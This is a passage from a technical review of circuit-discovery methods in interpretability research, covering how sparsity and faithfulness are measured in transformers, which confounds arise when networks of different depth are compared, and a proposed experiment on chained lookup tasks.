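| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than guessing. Edge Pruning had some advantage because it trains its masks on this measure, though on different prompts. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known code.

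### Circuit sizes and their denominators

The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues studied was CodeLlama-13B. Its task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. The table compares these two circuits with circuits found by hand in GPT-2 small, using edge counts from Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* The greater-than task is to complete a phrase like "from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year.

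| Model and task | Edges in circuit | Edges in model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 963 | about 32,500 | 3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 235 | about 32,500 | 0.7% |
| CodeLlama-13B, instructions | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | 0.027% |
| CodeLlama-13B, worked examples | 1,464 | 3,872,820 | 0.038% |

Both CodeLlama circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the edges. But the instruction circuit has slightly more edges than the IOI circuit, and looks a hundred times sparser only because CodeLlama has over a hundred times as many edges as the model containing the IOI circuit. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of edges, since every component connects to all earlier layers. If a circuit's size doubled, its share of the edges would halve, even though it used the same number of edges per layer.

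An edge between two heads is also a coarse unit. It carries a vector of thousands of numbers, and any head or MLP in the circuit keeps all its internal weights. CodeLlama-13B has 1,600 heads and 40 MLPs, so 1,041 edges could involve more than half of these components.

The instruction circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, close to the full model's 82%, but the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the examples. The circuit must have made some errors on examples the full model got right, offset by cases where it was right and the model was wrong.

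### Testing a circuit for composition

A circuit with few edges may still do the whole task in one step, so its small size is not evidence of composition. Four other properties are more relevant to whether a circuit is compositional.

The length of the **longest path** is easy to calculate by numbering the circuit's components in layer order. Each component gets a number one higher than the largest number among the components that feed into it, and the highest number in the circuit is the length of the longest path.

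The number of **serial steps** can be smaller than the number of components on that path, because some components may only pass a signal along or have little effect. Layer numbers are a poor guide to the number of steps, since a circuit that uses layers 0 and 10 may have only two steps, with nothing relevant in between.

**Reuse** means that several later components read the same intermediate result. A program that calculates a value once and uses it twice has this property, while a lookup table doesn't.

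The best evidence comes from reading and altering intermediate values. If a neuron supposedly represents "Texas", its activity should indicate the state on new prompts, and changing that activity to represent California should change the model's answer for the state capital from Austin to Sacramento.

Bhaskar and colleagues found a possible two-step chain in CodeLlama. In an expression like "True and False", a head in layer 8 attends from "and" to "True". A head in layer 10 then attends from "False" back to "and", where it can read the first head's result. The same pattern appeared when the first operand was a long expression in brackets. They suggest that the model may predict the value of that expression, go on to the next step and check the prediction later, which would let it do sequential work in parallel. They had not tested this by altering the intermediate values. If they are right,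 harder expressions would not always need longer paths.

The longest path in a random circuit may be longer in a deeper network simply because the network has more layers. Path lengths should therefore also be compared with a null model of random connected circuits that have the same number of edges at each depth as the circuit being tested.

### Transformers trained with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse models by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every update and setting the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also let only about a quarter of the units be active at each point in the network. Most of the models had 8 layers, and all of them learned to predict Python code.

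The researchers then found circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. Each node was a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge was a nonzero weight between two nodes. They trained a mask over the nodes to minimise both task error and the number of nodes kept, and fixed every removed node at its average activity. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

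At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model that was similarly good at predicting code. Part of this gap may come from counting edges rather than nodes. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only ten. Publishing node counts as well would show how much of the gap comes from using fewer nodes and how much from having fewer connections between them.

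#### A circuit for closing quotes

The simplest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The attention head it uses is in layer 10, so this model was deeper than most of the others.

1. The opening quote activates a channel for its type.
2. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active for either kind of quote. Another becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
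3. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
4. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes these connections as sufficient, because they still do the task without the rest of the model, and necessary, because the model fails when they are removed.

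This is a clear example of composition, but it has only two serial steps. The main accounts of the other two circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand also describe only two. To track a variable's type, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type, and a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that place. To count nested brackets, a head in layer 2 averages a signal for open brackets over the text, and a head in layer 4 tests whether the average is high enough. The researchers chose all three circuits for their apparent simplicity, so longer chains may exist elsewhere.

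The first head in the bracket circuit takes an average, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the full model to make a mistake. This happened in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a low loss on the prompts used to find the circuit.

#### What imposed sparsity can and can't test

These networks had few connections because the training method removed the rest. They show that sparse, understandable circuits can perform simple tasks, but not that ordinary training produces them. The larger circuits in the dense models suggest that it doesn't, although superposition may hide simpler ones. The results also don't show the effect of total depth, because Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of layers constant.

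They tried to connect a dense 4-layer model with a sparse one trained alongside it, using "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type of quote. In a second task, the effect was in the expected direction but weaker.

Sparse training needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense training for similar ability. The circuits were also hard to keep understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to write an account of when each weight matters and checked the accounts on new data. It found such accounts for only 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two small sparse models and 5–9% in two small dense ones. Removing weights may not simplify every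 network's computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular, but not its computation.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model, this time counted in nodes. On the third, only two of the sparse models did. But several checks suggested that the pruning method was finding circuits that the full models didn't use.

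One check compared a real task with a nonsense one. The real task was to complete sentences about a named person with "he" or "she", and about 10 nodes were enough. The nonsense task was to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of over 95%. As with the masks over random networks in the last section, the search had built a solution rather than finding one the model had already learned. This circuit was larger than the one for the real task, which is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still very few.

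Some nodes also changed roles. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. In another circuit, a head attended equally to every word, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The pruned version still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names.

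The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match Leo. In all the sentences used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the first person's gender or choose the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

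Including prompts on which the possible rules disagree can partly avoid this failure. The experiments also replaced removed nodes with zeros rather than the averages Gao and colleagues used, because zeros gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The results therefore count against the pruning method but don't settle whether weight-sparse training is useful.

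#### The normalisation loophole

Normalisation can hide the loss of nodes, just as it can hide the loss of a layer. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100, and 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, for a total of 10. Pruning keeps five of these nodes, which add 0.5, and shrinks the stream to a length of 5. The part in the correct direction is 10% of the stream's length in both cases, so after normalisation the answer gets the same score, as if the circuit were complete, even though the circuit supplies only 5% of the original signal.

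To close this loophole, a researcher can record the scaling factors in the full model and use them in the pruned one. In the replication, this led to much larger circuits. Their performance on same-gender prompts improved in a wider model but got worse in a narrower one, so fixing the scale isn't enough.

#### Random and adversarial ablation

The search can also leave out two important nodes whose effects on the score cancel, such as +5 and −5. Removing only one of them would change the score by 5.

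Researchers working on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, have proposed ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them. If each node has a 50% chance of being removed, half of the trials will remove exactly one of these two and reveal the problem. In a stricter version, an adversary chooses the most damaging subset. The adversary should choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise on each input and break even a faithful circuit. The researchers think this would also remove the need to fix the normalisation.

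Another strict test, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass than replacing values with their averages, and they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard.

### Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs

Faithfulness needs a baseline, since a random circuit of the same size might also do well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues propose comparing a circuit with many random ones. Suppose the claim is that a circuit is more faithful than 90% of random circuits, and it beats 95 out of 100. A circuit more faithful than exactly 90% would beat at least 95 about 6% of the time, so this result just misses the usual 5% significance threshold, though beating 96 would meet it.

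How hard the test is depends on which random circuits are used. A random set of edges often doesn't connect the input to the output, so outperforming it means little. A better comparison is with random circuits that do connect them and have the same number of edges in each layer as the circuit being tested. Even these are too easy for a learned mask to beat, so it needs the control from the last section, the same search on an untrained model, or a search on a nonsense task.

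Shi and colleagues also define three stricter tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the examples. In the independence test, the model without the circuit should retain no information about the full model's performance. For minimality, they add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of that path's edges. Removing any of the circuit's own edges should have a larger effect than removing a random one usually does.

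| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring completion | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be useful. For example, a circuit that always gives the model's answer but with slightly less confidence fails because it never outperforms the model. The minimality failures are better evidence about size. In two of the circuits found in trained models, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges with little effect, so the published sizes were too large.

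### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Geng and colleagues tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits scores higher on faithfulness. They made alternatives to published circuits by swapping some of their parts, and scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They judged which circuit was actually better by testing both on separate prompts, mostly measuring how often each gave the full model's answer. They replaced the values on edges outside the circuit with values from other prompts, which they call resampling. The table shows how often the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness when they changed the replacement values.

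| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring completion | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros, the choice between greater-than circuits was no better than chance. Some of the advantage of resampling comes from the final test, which also used resampling. For these four tasks, the median loss from choosing the worse circuit was one percentage point with resampling and 14 points with zeros.

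Circuits from automatic searches were harder to rank. Across EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-training method, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13–24% of pairs, even with resampling. Better search methods alone won't solve this, because a better circuit can still score lower than a worse one after the search has found it.

Geng and colleagues propose that the score ranks some pairs wrongly because replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs of the parts inside it. They took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring only about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. It would be worth running the same search on correctly ranked pairs, because if it reversed those rankings just as easily,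 the result would be much weaker evidence for the explanation.

A published circuit isn't always a good standard. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of the test prompts, but the docstring circuit did so on only 34%, and some automatic searches found circuits that did better.

A circuit's faithfulness can also depend on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on sentences that named the recipient first had a faithfulness of −0.12 on the same type of sentence and 0.20 when the names were in the opposite order. Circuits this unfaithful can't be used to measure sparsity, however small they are. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs six kinds of evaluation on a circuit, including a test of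 whether a search on a new sample of prompts gives a similar result.

### Benchmarks for circuit discovery

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits on four models and several tasks, including IOI, arithmetic and school science questions. Each method produces circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and MIB plots their faithfulness against size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB.

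The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve. A circuit can score high on it without being faithful. On IOI in GPT-2, one combination of methods scored 2.43 because its circuits gave the correct answer a much larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out the parts that suppress the correct answer. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. It is more relevant for explaining what the model does.

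Even the distance is a poor measure of sparsity. Random circuits score about 0.75, which is what they would score if size were on a linear scale and they failed at every size up to 50%. On that scale, circuits with less than 5% of the edges take up only a twentieth of the plot's width. The best methods score 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2, and such a small difference is weak evidence of which one finds the smallest circuit. The smallest size that reaches a fixed faithfulness is a better measure for comparing sparsity.

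Several methods improved on earlier results by combining scores from different searches or by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples. One entry, Isolating Path Effects, scored whole paths instead of edges. On IOI, it did very well in GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02, but poorly in Qwen 2.5, with 0.57. This may be partly because the Qwen model has twice as many layers and therefore far more paths to search.

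Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary trained model, so InterpBench uses small models trained to contain known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight model–task pairs and trains a separate network on known circuits to predict those in unseen models. Its results are preliminary and don't show that this works better than searching each model separately. Known circuits may also be unusually easy to judge. Among the circuits that Geng and colleagues found automatically, faithfulness measured with resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench and 18.0% in ordinary language models.

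Most of these benchmarks test whether a method finds the right parts of a circuit, but not whether anyone knows what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test explanations of each component and how the components work together. This addresses the composition claim more directly, because a method can find every edge of a circuit without identifying any of the intermediate results the circuit computes.

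## Comparing networks of different depth

The circuits in the last section show how much of one model a task needs, but testing the claim about depth requires comparing several networks. A sixteen-layer network may have a smaller share of important paths than a four-layer one for three reasons. First, longer paths can make the scores more uneven even without any learning. Second, the two networks may also differ in size or training. Third, training may concentrate computation in a smaller share of paths when a network is deeper, and only this would support the claim.

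### Concentration without learning

Suppose half of each neuron's outgoing weights have size 1 and half have size 3, and a path's score is the product of its weights' sizes. In a network with *L* layers of weights, a path with *k* large weights (those of size 3) scores 3^*k*. Since half of the weights leaving each neuron are large, *k* has a binomial distribution across paths, like the number of heads in *L* fair coin tosses. The fraction of paths with *k* large weights is C(*L*, *k*)/2^*L*, where C(*L*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *L* layers.

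The average weight has size 2, so the average path scores 2^*L*. The paths with *k* large weights therefore hold C(*L*, *k*) × 3^*k*/4^*L* of the total score, which is the probability of *k* heads in *L* tosses of a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time. A typical path has large weights in about half of its layers, but most of the score comes from paths with large weights in about three quarters of them. Such paths get rarer with depth, just as a fair coin is less likely to give 12 or more heads in 16 tosses (4%) than 3 or more in 4 (31%).

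With four layers, the paths with four large weights are 6.25% of all paths and hold 31.6% of the score. The next group, with three large weights, is 25% of all paths and holds 42.2%. The first group and 43.5% of the second together hold half of the score and make up 17.1% of all paths.

The last column of the table shows the same calculation for random weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a common way to initialize a network. The negative logarithms of these weights' sizes follow an exponential distribution, so the calculation uses a gamma distribution instead of a binomial.

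| Layers of weights | Paths for half the score, weights of 1 and 3 | Paths for half the score, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 29% |
| 2 | 22% | 21% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 11.5% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| 12 | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 2.2% | 0.7% |

All the layers in both columns are equally uneven. As depth increases, the number of paths needed to make up half the score rises steeply, even though they are a smaller share of all paths. If every neuron has 100 outgoing weights of size 1 or 3, half the score from a single input takes 17 million paths with four layers and about 4 × 10²² with twelve.

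### The independent-layers check

Readers can quickly check any published share of paths by multiplying the shares of neurons in each layer, as if the layers were independent. For the MNIST network from the section on whole paths, a tenth of the neurons in each of three hidden layers gives 0.1% of the paths, close to the published figure of just under 0.1%.

The match is less exact than it looks, because multiplying the shares of neurons that cover half of each layer's total doesn't give the share of paths that covers half of the network's total. If the top 10% of neurons in each of three layers hold half of that layer's total, the paths that run only through top neurons hold ½ × ½ × ½, or an eighth, of the network's total. Reaching half requires adding many paths that miss the top group in one or two layers. In the example with weights of 1 and 3, the share for one layer is 33%. Raising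 that to the fourth power for four layers gives 1.2%, but the correct share is 17.1%.

The participation ratio multiplies across independent layers. Dividing it by the number of units gives an effective share, which is 80% for a layer with equal numbers of 1s and 3s. For four such layers, the share is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

Independent layers with these neuron shares should therefore need more than 0.1% of the paths for half of the output, so the MNIST network seems more concentrated than the check predicts. But an untrained network has other sources of concentration. Each path to an output in the MNIST network crosses four layers of weights, which reduces the share of paths needed to 11.5% if the weights are random. For any input, about half of the ReLU neurons in each of the three hidden layers are off, which leaves an eighth of the paths active. About four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST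 image are black, and paths from them contribute nothing if the reference is a black image. If these effects are independent, the untrained network needs only about 0.3% of the paths (11.5% × ⅛ × ⅕) for half of the output.

This estimate is accurate only to within about an order of magnitude. It uses absolute scores, while the published coverage is a share of the net output, and random signs could make the two very different. The remaining gap between 0.3% and the published figure is too small to attribute to learning without measuring an untrained copy of the network.

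### Null models and what they remove

An **untrained network** with the same shape and the same kind of starting weights shows how much concentration exists without training. This concentration comes from counting, random weights and neurons that happen to be off. If the trained network's concentration differs, training changed it, but the cause could be as simple as weight decay shrinking most of the weights.

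**Shuffling the weights within each layer** of a trained network keeps the learned weight sizes but removes their arrangement. If the neurons with strong incoming weights also have strong outgoing weights, the trained network has more strong paths than the shuffled one, even though each layer contains the same set of weights. Shuffling also destroys the learned function and can change how many neurons are active, so that number is worth recording too.

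**Training on random labels** uses the same inputs and training method, and the network must still fit the examples, but no rule connects the inputs to the labels. If a network trained this way is as sparse as one trained on the real labels, the structure of the task doesn't explain the sparsity.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used the first two of these together. They measured how well a network's neurons split into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. They compared each small network with its untrained version and with 50 shuffled copies. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a study that tests many networks needs more shuffles.

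The two comparisons sometimes gave opposite results. In fully connected networks before pruning, penalties on weight size made the groups more distinct in absolute terms but less distinct relative to the shuffled copies. The penalties changed the sizes of the weights, which was enough to raise the absolute score.

Pruned networks need one more control, because pruning also determines which connections exist. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) adds a second kind of shuffle, which moves only the nonzero weights among the remaining connections. If the trained network still differs from these shuffled copies, the pattern of connections alone can't explain the result.

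Random labels are harder to use when comparing networks of different depths, because deeper networks can memorise more. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures the largest dataset that very narrow transformers can memorise. Its size grew with depth up to 16 layers, though less than proportionally. A set of random labels that a deep network fits easily may be close to the limit for a shallow one, so the dataset should be small enough for networks of every depth to fit easily.

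### Defining learned sparsity

Learned sparsity is an index's value in the trained network minus, or divided by, its value in a null model of the same depth. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. In the table below, the null model has an effective share of 75% per layer, the value for evenly spread random weights. Training lowers this share to 60% in every layer, regardless of the network's depth.

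| Layers of weights | Effective share of paths, null | Effective share of paths, trained | Difference | Ratio | Ratio per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.6% | 13.0% | 18.7 points | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 1.0 point | 36 | 1.25 |

The deeper network appears to have learned less sparsity when measured by the difference and far more when measured by the ratio, although both networks changed each layer by the same amount. The *L*-th root of the ratio gives the ratio per layer, which corrects for compounding along the path.

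The ratio per layer is the best test of whether training concentrates deeper networks more, while the plain ratio measures how concentrated whole paths become. Subtraction works better for indices that describe one layer at a time, such as the Gini coefficient of a layer's neurons, because these don't compound across layers. Researchers should choose between these methods before looking at the results.

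### What can be matched and what can't

The number of weights in a fully connected network is roughly proportional to depth × width². Two ordinary networks of different depth therefore can't have both the same width and the same number of weights. Using the same weights in every layer would avoid this constraint, but it creates a different kind of network.

Adding layers at a fixed width usually changes a network's loss as well as its size. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), going from 10 to 19 layers at a fixed width raised an ordinary language model's parameter count from 72.7 to 103.3 million and lowered its loss from 3.064 to 2.941. If the deeper model had sparser circuits, the cause could be its depth, its size or its lower loss.

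Giving networks the same number of parameters doesn't give them the same loss either. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained a 32-layer language model with 6.86 billion parameters and a 64-layer one with 6.38 billion. The deeper model's prediction loss was 0.12 nats higher. They argue that at any given width, adding layers beyond a certain depth makes the loss worse, so researchers who compare a series of very deep, narrow networks may mistake the effects of poor training for those of depth.

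Researchers can match networks on loss and on either width or number of parameters by saving checkpoints throughout training and comparing those with the same loss. The matched checkpoints will have trained for different lengths of time, and concentration can change during training, so it is best to plot concentration against loss for each network's whole run and compare the curves.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) is an example of a well-matched comparison of circuit sizes, although it doesn't vary depth. Its models had the same width, data, training schedule and final quality, and differed only in their activation function. The baseline's circuit had 53 components, while the alternatives had 26 to 36, and this difference appeared with every random seed. So a choice unrelated to depth can halve the size of a circuit. The counting rule had an even larger effect than the activation function: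 counting signed contributions changed the result by two to three orders of magnitude.

No single **learning rate** suits every depth equally well. The largest stable step can shrink with depth (see the section on pathways), so using one rate for all networks puts the deepest ones closest to instability, where large steps spread the signal. It is better to tune the rate separately for each depth, then repeat the runs at half and twice that rate to check whether the conclusion changes. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* describes a search of 60 trials per learning-rate schedule, and still reports less stable training in deeper models.

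Weight decay of the same strength can also affect networks of different depth differently, because it pushes a network toward a single pathway more strongly as depth increases. The simplest solution is to run the main comparison without weight decay, then repeat it with weight decay at several strengths.

**Residual connections** add paths of many different lengths, so either all the networks being compared should have them or none should. Researchers often add them only to the deeper networks, which would otherwise train badly, but then their effect can't be separated from the effect of depth.

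**Normalisation** rescales a layer using the activity of all its neurons, so the effect of one path depends on the others. Every network should use the same type of normalisation in the same places. Deeper networks will still have more normalisation steps, so the comparison should also include networks without normalisation, if they can be trained that way.

### What published comparisons show

Few published measurements compare sparsity across networks of different total depth. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* includes 12-layer runs but measures only their computing time.

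The most direct evidence is about how many neurons are active. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained versions of T5, a language model, that differed only in their number of layers. They measured the share of MLP neurons that were active at each position in the text. In the 32-layer version, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower versions went that low. The paper describes deeper models as "arguably sparser".

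Longer paths can't explain this result, because each measurement covers only one layer. Before training, about half of the ReLU neurons are active, because random weights give about as many positive sums as negative ones. In the standard version of T5, the average share of active neurons fell to 2.7% by the end of training.

The parameter count is a more serious problem, because adding layers also made the model bigger. Widening the layers at a fixed depth also lowered the share of active neurons, so the deeper models may have been sparser because they were larger. But widening raised the number of active neurons, so the wider models were less sparse by absolute count.

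Li, You and colleagues used the random-label control on a 12-layer image classifier. Even when every label was random, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Sparse activity can therefore develop without any meaningful relationship between images and labels, and the researchers suggest that training itself produces it. This weakens the link between sparse activity and compositional tasks, though they didn't repeat the control at other depths or measure contributions.

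By contrast, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that larger models had larger circuits, at least in absolute terms, with more heads and MLPs. They studied Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun's gender.

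These correlations are weak evidence about depth. The Pythia suite has only six models in this range, so a correlation needs to be about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only one of the four reaches that. The averages also include circuits from early in training, when the models couldn't yet do the tasks. And the models differ in width as well as depth. An easy first test would be to compare the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, which have the same width but 16 and 24 layers. These two have different numbers of heads per layer, so the comparison should use neurons or edges between MLPs instead of heads.

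The models' method for solving IOI varied less than the size of their circuits. Tigges and colleagues found the same three main steps in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences in the types of heads involved. The deeper models apparently didn't use their extra layers to add more steps for this task.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers trained on synthetic data. The ideal calculation for these data has a known number of steps, seven in the main example. Transformers with extra layers spread the same calculation across all their layers, and those with too few layers made worse predictions. If a deeper network performs the same steps over more layers, its circuit can contain more units and longer paths without being any more compositional.

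Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, compared networks of different depth before and after training. Sparsity research needs the same kind of comparison, but they measured how well the neural tangent kernel aligned with the task. This kernel describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. It is aligned with the task if training on one example improves the output on others with the same label but not on those with different labels. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST, alignment was similar at every depth before training but higher in the deeper networks afterward, so the difference must have developed during training. Alignment doesn't show how many paths or neurons a network uses, so this result can't replace a measurement of concentration.

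### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal and has no results yet. It uses small ReLU networks because their path scores can be calculated exactly and training many of them takes little compute.

In this task, each input contains a starting symbol (A, B, C or D) and four lookup tables, each of which maps every symbol to one of the four. The network looks up the starting symbol in the first table, looks up the result in the second, and so on, and outputs the result of each lookup. If the first table turns B into D and the second turns D into A, the first two answers for a starting symbol of B are D and A. There are about 17 billion possible inputs, so a network can process only a tiny fraction of them.

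In the control task, the inputs have the same format, but the network looks up the starting symbol separately in each of the four tables. Both tasks need four lookups and four answers, but only the first requires each lookup to use the previous result. Filan and colleagues built a similar pair of tasks from two half-width digits side by side. In one, the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the other, the two digits were identical and the network only had to name the digit. Their networks reached about 92% accuracy on the addition task and 99% on the naming task, so the new experiment should compare its two tasks at the same loss.

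The networks have 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of weights, in one series with a fixed width and another with a fixed number of weights. A network with one hidden layer can solve the chained task with 1,024 neurons, one for each possible chain of five symbols. A width of 2,048 gives the shallowest network room for this flat solution. A network that takes one step per hidden layer needs at most about 65 neurons in each layer. The table's figures are based on an assumed 69 inputs (64 for the tables, four for the starting symbol and one that is always 1) and 16 outputs.

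| Layers of weights | Width with about 174,000 weights | Weights with a width of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 174,000 |
| 4 | 274 | 8.6 million |
| 8 | 163 | 25 million |
| 16 | 108 | 59 million |

The two series share their shallowest network, so there are seven network shapes in total. Training each shape with ten seeds on each of the chained task, the control and random labels takes 210 runs. The untrained and shuffled null models need no additional training. Each trained network should count as one data point, however many inputs the researcher measures on it. In the pruning experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, test error varied by about 3.4% between repeated runs, and concentration may vary more.

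The first measure is the effective number of paths, along with its per-layer ratio to the null model. If a ReLU network has no biases, scaling an input up from zero doesn't switch any neuron on or off. A path's contribution relative to a zero input is then the input value times the weights along the path, as long as all the path's neurons are on. An extra input fixed at 1 makes up for the missing biases.

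Two passes through the network give the participation ratio of all the paths without listing them. One pass uses the absolute values of the inputs and of the weights between active neurons, and gives Σ|*c*|. The other uses their squares and gives Σ*c*². In the small network from the section on whole paths, the input (1, 1) has two active paths, which contribute 2 and 1. The passes give 3 and 5, so the effective number of paths is 3²/5 = 1.8.

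The second measure is the size of the smallest circuit of neurons that reaches 90% faithfulness. The search ranks neurons by their contributions, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and replaces the activity of the rest with values from other inputs. Comparing networks requires both the number of neurons in the circuit and their share of the network, because the width changes in one of the series.

**The faithfulness checks** use inputs that played no part in the search.

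1. Compare each circuit with random connected circuits that have the same number of neurons in each layer.
2. Run the same search on an untrained network.
3. Find the neurons that represent the symbol after the second step and replace their activity with activity from an input where that symbol is different. The final answer should change to whatever the third and fourth tables give for the new symbol.

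A short pilot should show whether every network can learn the task and fit the random labels. If the deepest ones fail, the researcher can add residual connections to every network in the series. The calculation would still be exact and take two passes. Normalisation rules out this exact calculation, so if the networks need it, the researcher would have to use path scores integrated in small steps.

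Before the main runs, the researcher should write down the tuned learning rates, the target loss and the main comparison. For that comparison, it is most useful to check whether the ratio per layer rises more with depth on the chained task than on the control.

| Possible result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Trained and untrained networks have the same effective share of paths at each depth | Counting and random weights explain the concentration |
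| The total ratio rises with depth, but the ratio per layer stays the same | Training concentrates each layer equally, and depth only compounds the effect |
| The ratio per layer rises on both tasks and with random labels | Deeper networks learn more concentrated paths, but composition isn't the reason |
| The ratio per layer rises only on the chained task, in both series, and faithful circuits become smaller | The depth claim, for tasks that need several steps |
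| The ratio per layer rises in only one series | Width or the number of weights may explain the result |
| The ratio per layer rises, but faithful circuits don't become smaller | Path scores are more concentrated, but the task needs just as many neurons |
| Replacing the symbol after the second step changes the final answer as predicted | The composition claim, for the networks that pass |
| The ratio per layer falls with depth in both series | Evidence against the depth claim |

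## Testing whether sparse circuits go with better generalisation

The experiment proposed in the last section would show whether depth makes circuits sparser, but not whether sparser circuits help a network generalise to new inputs. If they do, then among networks that fit the same training set equally well, those with fewer important units should make fewer errors on test examples. Sparsity should also appear no later than the rise in test accuracy. The strongest evidence would come from making a network sparser, keeping everything else the same, and seeing test accuracy improve.

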